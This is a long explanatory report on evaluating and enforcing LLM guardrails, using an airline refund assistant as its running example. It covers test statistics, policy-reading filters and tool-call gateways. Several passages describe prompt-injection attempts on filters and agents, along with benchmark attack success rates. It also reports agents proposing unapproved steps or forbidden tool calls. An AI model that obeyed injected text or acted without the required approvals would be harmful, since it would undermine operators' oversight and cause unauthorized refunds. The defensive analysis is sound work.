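If the true failure rate were about 1%, a run of 300 tests would have a 5% chance of being clean, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound at about 1%. When no test fails, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Fox's 200 clean answers give a bound of about 1.5%, and a team would need about 3,000 clean tests to reach 0.1%. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

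At a failure rate of 1%, the airline would still give 100 bad answers in 10,000 conversations. Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. Rude replies would embarrass the airline, but 100 mistaken refunds of $5,000 each would cost it $500,000.

The bound holds only for traffic that resembles the tests. If all 300 prompts were insults in English, the result doesn't apply to polite requests for refunds or insults in French. Magooda and colleagues similarly note that when their defect rate is zero, the application has failed none of the current tests, but the harm can still happen in the real world.

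The tests must also be independent, and prompts from templates often are not. Suppose the 300 prompts came from 10 templates with 30 variations each. In the worst case, all the variations of a template succeed or fail together, so the developer has in effect run only 10 tests and the upper bound is 26%. Most template sets will fall between this case and full independence, so it is useful to ask how many templates were used as well as how many prompts. A team that has corrected its application until it passes a fixed set of prompts also needs new prompts to estimate how often the application fails on others.

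Finally, an unflagged test counts as a pass only if the grader would have detected a failure. The judge that Liu and colleagues checked against people detected 69.6% of wrong answers. At that rate, 300 tests without a flag put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1.4% rather than 1%. With their weaker set-up, which detected 26.1%, the bound would be 3.8%. Both figures assume that the grader misses failures at random. If it always misses the same kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

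Fox suggests that teams without a statistician keep running simulations until the scores stop changing. This works when some tests fail, but if none do, the score stays at 100% from the first test and a team could stop far too early.

### One classifier for tests and live traffic

According to the documentation for Google's Genkit, a developer can use the Guardrails API both to block text that scores above a threshold in a live application and to grade a file of recorded answers before release. Using one list of policies for both purposes saves work, but the test can miss the same violations that the live filter misses.

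Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 adversarial prompts, and the classifier, used as a guardrail, blocks 80 of those answers. If the developer then grades the remaining answers with the same classifier at the same threshold, it will pass all 20 harmful ones, because it has already blocked everything it would flag. The report will show a violation rate of 0% when the true rate is 2%. A different grader that also detects 80% of violations, but whose misses are unrelated to the classifier's, would flag about 16 of the 20.

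Switching the guardrail off during the test helps only partly. The classifier would then report 80 harmful answers, which gives the developer some information about the model, but it would still miss the 20 that will reach users. Using a stricter threshold for tests than for live traffic would catch some harmful answers that narrowly escape the live filter, but not those that the classifier scores close to zero.

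Microsoft argues for using the same evaluators in development, in the automatic checks before each release and on a sample of live traffic, so that scores are comparable across stages. This is a strong argument about measurement, not about blocking. If the airline's violation rate rose from 0.5% one month to 1.5% the next and it had changed evaluators in between, it could not tell whether the assistant had got worse or the new evaluator was stricter. With the same evaluator, it is much more likely that the assistant got worse. Even an evaluator that missed 30% of violations in both months would show that the rate had tripled.

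The comparison between tests and live use is weaker because tests contain mostly attacks, while live traffic contains mostly ordinary questions, and a grader may handle one better than the other. A shared grader can also miss the same kinds of violation in both. If it passes every wrong answer about bereavement fares, the airline will see a violation rate of zero for those answers before and after release, and the matching results will seem to confirm each other.

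Microsoft's tests and live filters are only partly independent. The tests for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm use language models as graders, while the live filters use classifiers, so each may catch some of the other's mistakes. But the default filters cover the same four harms, so violations of a rule outside those categories can get past both. For copyrighted text the overlap is complete, because Microsoft's evaluator calls Azure AI Content Safety, which Microsoft also sells as a live filter. Using GPT-4o as both attacker and grader carries a similar risk. If the model doesn't associate a topic with harm, it may neither write a prompt about it nor flag the answer. Neither company's documentation reports how often such mistakes coincide.

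An independent check would answer that. The simplest is for people to read a random sample of the answers that the classifier passed. Google's guide calls for human raters where the classifier's score is uncertain. This is sensible for borderline cases but will not find blind spots, where the classifier is confident and wrong. The sample can be small, since if 2% of the passed answers are violations, reading 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. An automated grader from another company costs less than human raters to run on every conversation, but it may have learned from similar data and share some of the same blind spots.

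User reports, which Google Play requires, are also independent of the classifier, but they are incomplete because a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. The airline's payment records are a better check on refunds than any review of the text. Once the airline has decided that the $200 limit applies to each booking, a short program can add up the refunds and list every booking that went over the limit without staff approval, including the one where a customer asked for $190 twice.

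## From 2025: filters that read a policy in the developer's own words

A classifier with fixed harm categories learns from labelled examples what unsafe texts have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It is never given the written policy, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. In 2025 they gained a practical alternative, a language model that receives the written policy along with each text and judges the text against it.

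Llama Guard had accepted rewritten lists of harms since 2023. The newer models are meant to apply any rule, so the airline could give one its fare policy. The wording of the policy then matters much more, because a model that works from the policy alone has no labelled examples to guide it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study from Spotify, points out that a large set of such examples reduces the effect of individual misunderstandings of a guideline.

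### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, 20b and 120b, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone can download, modify and run the models. OpenAI based them on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it had trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

The developer sends the model a policy and the content to judge, which can be a user's message, an answer or a whole conversation. The model writes its reasoning and then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests a bare 0 or 1 where speed matters most. A fuller format adds the IDs of the relevant rules, a confidence level and a short rationale. As with OpenAI's older filter, the developer decides what to do with the result.

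OpenAI's main test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the results:

| Model | All policies judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
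| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

After the extra training, the 120b model scored almost 14 points higher than the model it came from, but it still got at least one policy wrong in more than half the cases. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for complex risks.

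The written reasoning helps a reviewer follow a verdict, but it does not reliably show how the model reached that verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. A reviewer should therefore check the cited rule against the conversation.

Customers can also try to influence the filter, because it reads what they write. An airline customer could type that the correct verdict is 0. OpenAI tested something similar, using user messages to try to trick the models into producing a phrase that the developer had forbidden. The 120b model resisted in 78.9% of cases and the 20b model in only 43.9%, both worse than the models they came from. OpenAI ran these tests in ordinary chat, a use it doesn't recommend for these models, so the rates may differ when the models classify content.

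The other drawback is speed. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, timed the 20b model on four A100 graphics processors. It took 8.1 seconds per case at its low reasoning setting, 22.1 at medium and 63.0 at high, while Llama Guard 3 took 0.8. The high setting was also the least accurate. Its F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and detection rate, was 82.0, compared with 90.5 at the low setting. Most of the researchers' tests concerned general harms.

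Few airline customers would wait even eight seconds for each answer to begin. OpenAI reduces the delay by using small, fast classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes by running the check while the user is already reading. Safety reasoning still used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. The second classifier can also catch only the violations that the first one selects. If the airline's fast filter selects 95% of the conversations with violations, and the slower one detects 80% of those, together they detect 76% of all conversations with violations.

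### A policy for the airline assistant

OpenAI recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples close to the boundary. A short one for the airline might look like this:

> Instructions: Read the conversation and the flight and payment records. List the ID of every violated rule, or answer "none". If the records do not settle the question, answer "review".
>
> Definitions: "Approval" means an approval number in the airline's system. A customer's statement is not approval.
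>
> R1. The assistant must not refund more than $200 in total on one booking without approval.
>
> R2. The assistant must not pay a refund before the customer passes the identity check.
>
> R3 (exception to R1). If the airline cancelled the flight, R1 does not apply. The assistant may refund the full fare, but must first offer a seat on another flight. If it does not, report R3.
>
> A1. The assistant must state the bereavement rule correctly: the airline accepts no claims after travel.
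>
> A2 (condition on A1). If the customer reports different advice from the airline, the assistant must also pass the case to staff. If it does not, report A1, not A2.
>
> A3. The assistant must not promise a date on which a refund will arrive.
>
> Examples: For refunds of $120 and $90 on one booking without approval, answer "R1". For the statement "Some airlines accept claims after travel, but we do not", answer "none".

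Now suppose a customer passes the identity check and asks for a $380 refund for a return flight the airline cancelled. The assistant pays it at once and says an email will confirm it. The customer then explains that the trip was for a funeral and the airline's website had promised a bereavement fare on the outbound flight, even after travel. The assistant replies, correctly, that the airline does not accept claims after travel.

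| Rule | Read on its own | Read with the whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Violated: $380 without approval | Waived: the airline cancelled the flight |
| R2 | Not violated | Not violated |
| R3 | Has no meaning without R1 | Violated: the assistant offered no other flight |
| A1 | Not violated: the answer was correct | Violated: the assistant did not pass the case to staff |
| A3 | Not violated | Not violated |

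The correct answer is R3 and A1. A filter that ignored the exception and the condition would return R1. Both answers mean "violation", so a test that scored only safe or unsafe would mark both as correct. But an airline acting on R1 would investigate a legitimate refund and would not call back a customer who, like Jake Moffatt, may have relied on bad advice.

### SafePyramid: testing whole policies

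*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability. The researchers, at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, created 1,000 conversations in ten areas such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. They wrote three policies for each conversation, containing 61,699 distinct rules in total. A model had to list every rule the chatbot in the conversation had violated.

At the first level, each policy has about 16 rules that a model can judge separately. Some concern only the topic of the conversation, not what the chatbot did, as A3 does in the airline example. The second level adds exceptions and conditions like R3 and A2, which brings the average to 29 rules. The third has 33 rules on average and expresses them through an invented framework, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows. One such framework, the "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol", defines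 terms such as "Lapsed Standing" that the model must learn from the policy.

Language models wrote the conversations, policies and labels. After one model wrote a policy, three others judged each rule, cited evidence from the conversation and settled the label by majority vote. At the third level, a model could vote only if it had passed a short quiz on the framework. Experts then reviewed random samples in two rounds and agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. The researchers removed cases the experts disputed or found ambiguous.

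The main results are exact-match rates, the share of cases in which a model listed all the violated rules and no others:

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
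| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Zhang and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 first because it did best on a measure that gives partial credit, although Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches at two of the three levels. The scores leave out cases that a model refused to judge, and GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of cases when given whole policies.

Exact match is a strict test because one mistake in the list makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 rules right in only 52% of cases and all 33 in 26%. Judging only whether a conversation is safe or unsafe would be far easier. The average conversation violates at least five rules, so a filter that always answered "unsafe" would rarely be wrong.

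GPT-5.5 was often close. The researchers also counted the cases in which, for a typical conversation, a model missed at most one violated rule and wrongly added at most one. GPT-5.5 met this standard in 84.8%, 74.6% and 44.5% of cases at the three levels.

The harm from a wrong rule ID depends on how the developer uses the filter's answer. If the airline blocks a reply whenever any rule is violated, a wrong ID does no immediate harm. If it uses the IDs to decide which cases go to the refunds team, or to count how often the assistant breaks each rule, wrong IDs will misdirect cases or skew the counts. SafePyramid gives little indication of how often a filter would flag harmless conversations, because its conversations contain so many violations.

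The lowest figures probably exaggerate the difficulty for the airline, whose policy uses ordinary words. Some of the failures may also be mistakes in the labels. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, about 15% of the 16-rule policies would have at least one wrong label. But the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is too large for label errors to explain, and it occurred as soon as the policies included exceptions and conditions. The researchers did not measure how well people do on the same task, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

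### Smaller models trained for the job

A guardrail that runs on every message needs to be cheap to run as well as accurate, so several groups have trained small models to read policies. Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One built one of these, AdaGuard, and described it in October 2026. It has about four billion parameters. Given a user's message and a list of policies, it estimates whether the case is difficult under each policy, and writes out its reasoning only where it is.

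The researchers taught the model when to reason by comparing its verdicts with and without reasoning during training. They gave the highest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when it turned a correct one wrong. Late in training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts for which the model used it and turned about 17% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 6 percentage points.

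The researchers then tested the model on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of its training:

| Model | F1 on new policies | Average time per case, all tests |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning when difficult | 88.2 | 7.5 s |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 88.2 | 11.6 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low setting | 86.7 | 8.1 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general model | 88.8 | 3.9 s |

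Selective reasoning was as accurate as constant reasoning and took about two-thirds of the time. However, Gemma 4, which has no special training as a guardrail, was faster and slightly more accurate. AdaGuard's main advantage is that it needs less memory, which makes it cheaper to run. An F1 of 88 on AdaGuard's test is not comparable with SafePyramid's exact-match rates, because the test only required models to decide whether a message violated any of the policies.

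The policies in this test came from the same automated process as the training data and were based on public collections of harmful content. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would apply refund rules, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues say the next step is to test policies from real applications. They also have not fully tested the model on badly written policies, and a developer's first draft may well be badly written.

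In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) reduced the delay further by training a model of similar size to do most of its reasoning in internal numerical states instead of written words. The model took about 0.7 seconds per case on average and still named the rules it judged to be violated. It was 96.9% accurate on one test similar to its training data, but 72.2% on a harder one with longer lists of rules.

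Training on harm categories alone does not prepare a small model for this work. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* that recent versions of Llama Guard often classed records of web agents' actions as safe when the actions clearly broke a written policy.

### What the evidence says about writing a policy

An exception should stand next to the rule it changes. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy, its exact-match rate on policies with exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the grouping from that of asking about a single rule, but a developer can do both. The airline could ask about R1 with R3, then A1 with A2, then the two remaining rules, which would take three requests per conversation instead of one. GPT-5.5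 also improved on policies with exceptions and conditions when tested this way, but it did slightly worse on separate rules, so splitting a simple policy may not be worth the extra requests.

The policy should also distinguish what the chatbot itself claims from views it attributes to others. Zhang and colleagues examined a rule that forbade a chatbot to suggest that AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had generated. The chatbot had mentioned that some people might argue for credit but that most guidelines rule out AI authors, and GPT-5.5 still flagged the response. Among sampled mistakes where the conversation clearly showed whether the rule was broken, 54% came from matching key phrases like this without checking who held the view or whether the chatbot rejected it. The airline's example about other airlines' bereavement rules is meant to prevent the same mistake.

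GPT-5.5 also ignored qualifiers. It applied a rule against exact deletion deadlines when a chatbot had only suggested deleting data "after the event, perhaps". Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, missing other facts that ruled it out. Under the invented frameworks, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported the condition instead of the rule it modified, which is why A2 states which ID to report. The researchers did not test rewritten versions of these rules, so it is unknown whether clearer wording would have prevented the mistakes.

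Palla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to sort 2,115 requests for music playlists that moderators had labelled, using differently worded versions of a policy with nearly the same meaning. The version with headings and bullet points was the most accurate, and the wordiest was the least. In a separate test, adding facts and examples improved accuracy on average, though not equally in every category. Longer policies can therefore help if the extra text adds information. The experiment used one small model from 2024, so the ranking of formats may not hold for newer models.

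OpenAI's early testing suggests that policies for gpt-oss-safeguard work best at 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words), though the model can handle about 10,000. OpenAI advises developers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. It found that adding more policies to a request slightly reduces accuracy. The airline's policy is short enough to leave room for more examples.

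Much of the difficulty comes before the choice of format. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published ready-made policies that developers can edit, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. The airline would still have to decide for itself what its assistant should do when a customer reports earlier bad advice.

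### More flexible, less predictable

With this kind of filter, the airline can change its refund limit by editing one sentence, and can test the new policy on old conversations before using it. The same change could take weeks of labelling with a trained classifier. But editing a policy can have unintended effects. Rewording it can shift verdicts in either direction, whereas lowering a classifier's threshold can only make it flag more.

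Changes that should have no effect can do this too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports tests in which researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of cases, the swap cut the share of acceptable items that Google's Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged from 26% to 4%, but raised the share of violations it missed from 6% to 46%. When Li and colleagues changed the order of the rules, the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a small model trained to read policies, fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The models in both tests are small. A general model that reasoned before answering lost no accuracy in the reordering test, but it still gave inconsistent verdicts in about 11% of cases.

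A policy change that should alter the filter's verdict may also have no effect. Li and colleagues took conversations that violated a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". It did so only 36% of the time with DynaGuard-8B, compared with 82% for the general model with reasoning. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness with images, such as medical nudity that one policy allows and another forbids. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 for changing its verdict when the policy changed, and Llama Guard 4 scored only 1.6. A model trained on pairs of policies with opposite answers for the same image reached 72.1, so training can reduce the problem. If the airline deletes an outdated rule, its filter may still enforce it.

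*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) adds another reason for caution. A written policy is only one of several layers of instructions that a model receives, and the model may give priority to others, so it may not follow even a firmly worded rule.

A developer can manage much of this by treating the policy like software, keeping every version, recording the reason for each edit, and rerunning a fixed set of labelled conversations before release. Average accuracy is not enough to compare versions. Two of Palla and colleagues' versions, which differed in little more than punctuation and brevity, were both about 79% accurate but gave different answers on some of the same requests. Two versions with that accuracy could in principle disagree on up to 42% of cases, if they never made a mistake on the same one. The airline should therefore look at each conversation whose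 verdict changed and decide whether it intended the change.

To avoid depending on a policy's wording, *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes comparing each new text with stored cases that have already been decided. The verdicts of cases that are similar enough are counted as votes. To change the policy, the developer relabels the affected cases. This method should be more stable, but the airline would first need a collection of decided cases that covers its rules. The airline can avoid the uncertainty for rules that depend only on recorded facts, such as the $200 limit, by writing them as code.

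## From late 2025: rules enforced on what agents do

When the airline's assistant pays a refund, the customer may see only "Your refund is on its way". The reply is the same for $80 and $800, so a filter that checks only the reply cannot detect a wrong amount. The amount is in the tool call that the model sends to the payment system, and blocking the reply after that system has paid does not reverse the payment.

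In late 2025, vendors began to offer checks that run after an agent makes a tool call and before software carries it out. These checks rely mainly on exact rules. A program tests each rule against recorded facts, such as an amount or an approval number, and the same facts always give the same result.

### An instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to limit refunds is to state the limit in the system prompt. Varshney and colleagues found that this prevents most violations when a user makes a single direct request. But it only makes a forbidden refund less likely. As Microsoft points out, the instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as customers' messages, retrieved documents and tool results, some of which an attacker may have written. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the model as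 untrusted and putting the control where other software acts on the model's output.

Adding rules to a prompt can even backfire. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to plan responses to 200 real security incidents from a financial-sector organisation. The models chose from five steps, such as collecting evidence, isolating a computer from the network and restoring it. They only proposed plans for an analyst to review. The prompt always marked isolating and restoring a computer as steps that required approval. In half the runs, it also explained each rule in a line.

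With the rules added, the share of Claude's plans that broke at least one rose from 36% to 87%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 54% to 47%. Barbieri and colleagues do not identify the cause. In every violation, the model had recommended a step without a recorded approval. An analyst would review these proposals anyway, so some may have been reasonable, and 87% is not a rate of dangerous actions. But because the same wording had opposite effects on the two models, a developer that switches models has to test its prompt again.

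The researchers then ran a short program that deleted every unapproved step. It removed 466 steps from the 800 plans, 431 of them restorations. No plan lost a step that the analysts had taken in the same incident, but this is weak evidence that the deletions were harmless, because the analysts' records contained no restorations and deleting one could not count as a loss. The program could also enforce required steps and their order, but no plan broke those rules, so the results cover only approvals.

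### A refund request in AgentCore Policy

AWS sells this kind of check as Policy, part of its AgentCore platform for running agents. It released a preview on 2 December 2025, together with a service that scores samples of live traffic (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). AWS announced Policy's general availability on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

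The developer connects the agent to its tools through a gateway, a service that receives each tool call and decides whether to pass it on. The developer can then write a rule in plain English. The airline might write: "Allow the support assistant to issue refunds when the amount is $200 or less." A language model translates this into Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for writing permissions:

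```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-assistant" &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. The conditions after "when" must all be true.

To validate the rule, the service first compares it with a list of the agent's tools and their inputs, which would reveal a misspelt tool name. It then converts the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for conditions that nothing can meet or that everything meets. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer to be both a gold and a platinum member, when the author meant either.

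When the developer attaches the rules to a gateway, the service also checks how they interact. In an example from AWS, one rule allows refunds under $100 for gold members and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum members, so together they block every refund to a gold member. The same analysis can show whether a new set of rules allows more or fewer requests than the old one.

The gateway denies everything that no rule permits. A "forbid" rule overrides any "permit", so the airline could use one to stop all refunds in an emergency. If the rules would always deny a tool, the gateway leaves it off the list that the agent receives.

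Suppose one customer asks for a $150 refund and another for $380. Using the process set out in AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway would handle the two tool calls like this:

| Step | $150 request | $380 request |
|---|---|---|
| Read the role from the login token | support-assistant | support-assistant |
| Read the tool and amount from the call | issue_refund, 150 | issue_refund, 380 |
| Is the role correct? | Yes | Yes |
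| Is the amount 200 or less? | Yes | No |
| Does any rule permit the call? | Yes | No |
| Result | The payment system receives the call | The gateway denies the call |

The role comes from the login token, so the model cannot change it, but the model fills in the refund amount. The rule therefore guarantees that no single refund through the gateway exceeds $200, but not that the customer was owed $150.

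A developer can first run the rules in log-only mode, which records each decision but lets every call through. The airline would check the calls marked "deny" for legitimate refunds, and should also read a sample of those marked "allow" for refunds that the rule wrongly permits. Until the rules are enforced, it needs some other limit on refunds.

Some tool calls contain free text, which a rule cannot check by comparing numbers. On 17 June 2026 AWS added its content filters to the policy service (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026), so a rule can now call a filter and use its score. For example, a bank could block a dispute report if the filter's confidence score for the text containing a Social Security number is at least 0.2. Although the rule applies this threshold exactly, the score is still a classifier's estimate.

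### Approvals and running totals

Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so two refunds of $190 on one booking would both pass the airline's rule. By August 2026 AWS had released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can also use the record of an agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank agent that may refund more than $500 only if a supervisor approved that charge in the previous 30 minutes.

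The airline could likewise require a recorded approval for refunds above $200. A customer's claim that a supervisor had already agreed would not satisfy this rule. Another rule could apply the limit to the total refunds requested on a booking. If a customer requested two refunds of $190, the gateway would allow the first but deny the second without an approval, because it would bring the total to $380.

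According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history covers only one session and at most 24 hours. If the airline's limit applies to a booking for as long as it exists, the payment system has to keep the total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's mathematical analysis no longer works on a set of rules if any of them depend on history. The service can still check that a rule is well formed and names real tools, but it can no longer prove that two rules conflict. AWS gave this as its reason for creating a separate language.

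### Microsoft's checkpoints

AWS's gateway checks an agent's traffic from outside, while Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, announced on 2 June 2026, also covers points inside the agent's process. Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework* (2026) names five checkpoints: the input, the language model, the agent's state, tool execution and the output. Microsoft's documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, lists eight, including one before and one after each tool call.

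At each checkpoint, the agent's software supplies the relevant facts, such as earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data. Classifiers and LLM judges can add their findings. A fixed rule, written in Cedar or another policy language, then produces one of five verdicts: allow the step, allow it with a warning, deny it, send it to a person for approval, or change the content, for example by removing personal data.

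The airline could use this to combine different kinds of check. Before a refund, a rule would send any amount above $200 to staff. Before a reply, an LLM judge would compare the answer with the fare policy, and a rule would block the reply if the judge found a contradiction. The second check would let the airline enforce a rule that no program can evaluate directly, but it would only be as reliable as the judge.

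Microsoft describes the decisions as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same verdict. But those inputs include the findings of classifiers and judges. If an LLM judge gives different answers about the same reply, the same rule will produce different verdicts.

If a check fails to run, the verdict is "deny", whereas Google's Go sample for the Guardrails API does the opposite. Denial is the safer default for refunds because a customer can wait for a payment more easily than the airline can recover one.

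The main practical benefit is that a security team can write one set of controls for agents built with different tools. In Microsoft's demonstration, the same rules file stops an email agent from writing to external recipients in both a Python and a Node program. But the specification only returns a verdict, and the agent's software must request that verdict at each checkpoint and enforce it. AWS's gateway likewise covers only the calls that pass through it. With either product, the airline should configure its payment system to accept refund requests only through the route that includes the check.

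The specification was still in public preview, according to its documentation. Microsoft released it alongside ASSERT, a tool that turns written policies into tests. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor AWS's preview notice reports how many violations the checks prevent or how many legitimate tasks they interrupt.

### What enforcement prevents and what it costs

In the academic study *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks each tool call against exact rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs. The rules can use the current contents of the company's database and the history of earlier calls. If a fact is missing, the guard denies the call. They proved that the guard's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules.

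They tested it on τ²-bench, the simulated customer service tasks on which Anthropic found gaps in an airline policy. The test had 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, and the researchers wrote 45 rules for them. Five Qwen models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, attempted every task under three conditions:

| | No guard | Guard that only refuses | Guard that explains the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
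| Forbidden calls that changed a record | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Conversations flagged by an LLM judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the guard passes on only the calls its rules allow. There were 33 calls to prevent, in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%). The true number may be higher, since the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had agreed to each change.

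The guard stopped 1,702 calls in total, but this overstates the harm it prevented. Without a guard, most calls that broke a rule changed nothing, often because the agent asked for a tool it did not have. A vendor's count of blocked calls can mislead in the same way.

Explaining refusals appears to reduce their effect on task completion. The guard that only refused lowered completion by 3.8 percentage points, more than chance would easily explain. With explanations, the drop was 1.8 points, which could be chance. Agents that received an explanation also repeated a refused call less often, after 22% of refusals instead of 30%. When the airline's gateway denies a $380 refund, it should therefore tell the assistant that the refund needs staff approval, so the assistant can request it instead of trying again.

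With explanations, completion of airline tasks rose from 68.8% to 71.2%, while completion of retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls, which may account for part of the drop.

Sankar and colleagues also had the guard search for a permitted version of each call it refused. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of a wrong value, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. The search typically took two milliseconds. The researchers ran it only after the conversations had ended, so its effect on task completion is unknown.

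A second test used a benchmark called DTap to measure resistance to attack. When the attacker addressed the agent directly, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. When the attack was hidden in material the agent read, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read records, not to change them, and completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the travel tasks, it fell from 66.6% to zero. The overall figures therefore show mainly that an agent does less harm when it cannot change records.

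The telecom tasks allow a fairer comparison, because few of the legitimate ones required changing a record. Agents completed about 75% of the legitimate tasks with or without the guard, and the guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%. An airline assistant that issues refunds would need broader permissions, and this test does not show how well the guard would protect it.

### What exact rules cannot decide

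The agent changed no records in any of the 289 attacks that succeeded despite the guard. The harm came from what it wrote, such as a false statement of company policy. A check on tool calls cannot prevent such statements. It would not have stopped an answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, which involved no transaction.

The airline's policy from the previous section contains both kinds of requirement:

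| Requirement | What an exact rule can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No more than $200 per booking without approval | Refund total, approval number | Nothing |
| Identity check before a refund | Result of the check | Nothing |
| Offer another flight before refunding a cancelled one | Whether the airline cancelled the flight | Whether the assistant made the offer |
| State the bereavement rule correctly | Nothing | Whether the answer is correct |
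| Pass the case to staff if the customer reports different advice | Whether the assistant passed it on | Whether the customer reported different advice |
| Do not promise a payment date | Nothing | Whether the answer contains a promise |

A developer can redesign the application so that exact rules cover more of the policy. If the assistant had to offer replacement flights through a tool that recorded each offer, a rule could deny the refund until an offer was on record. The assistant could also answer questions about bereavement fares with a fixed text approved by the airline, although the application would still have to recognise those questions.

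Other requirements don't suit this approach. AWS gives the example of a requirement that agents always act in the customer's best financial interest. It specifies no action to allow or deny, so AWS recommends putting it in the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. A policy engine also cannot enforce a rule that requires changing text, such as removing a Social Security number before storing a note, because it only permits or denies the call.

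For requirements that both methods can check, exact rules have clear advantages because they are fast, give the same result each time and make no exceptions for persuasive customers. Sankar and colleagues compared their exact guard with ToolSafe, which uses a language model to judge each call. ToolSafe reduced the share of conversations in which a forbidden call took effect from 2.0% to 1.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the comparison favours the exact guard, because its own rules defined which calls were forbidden.

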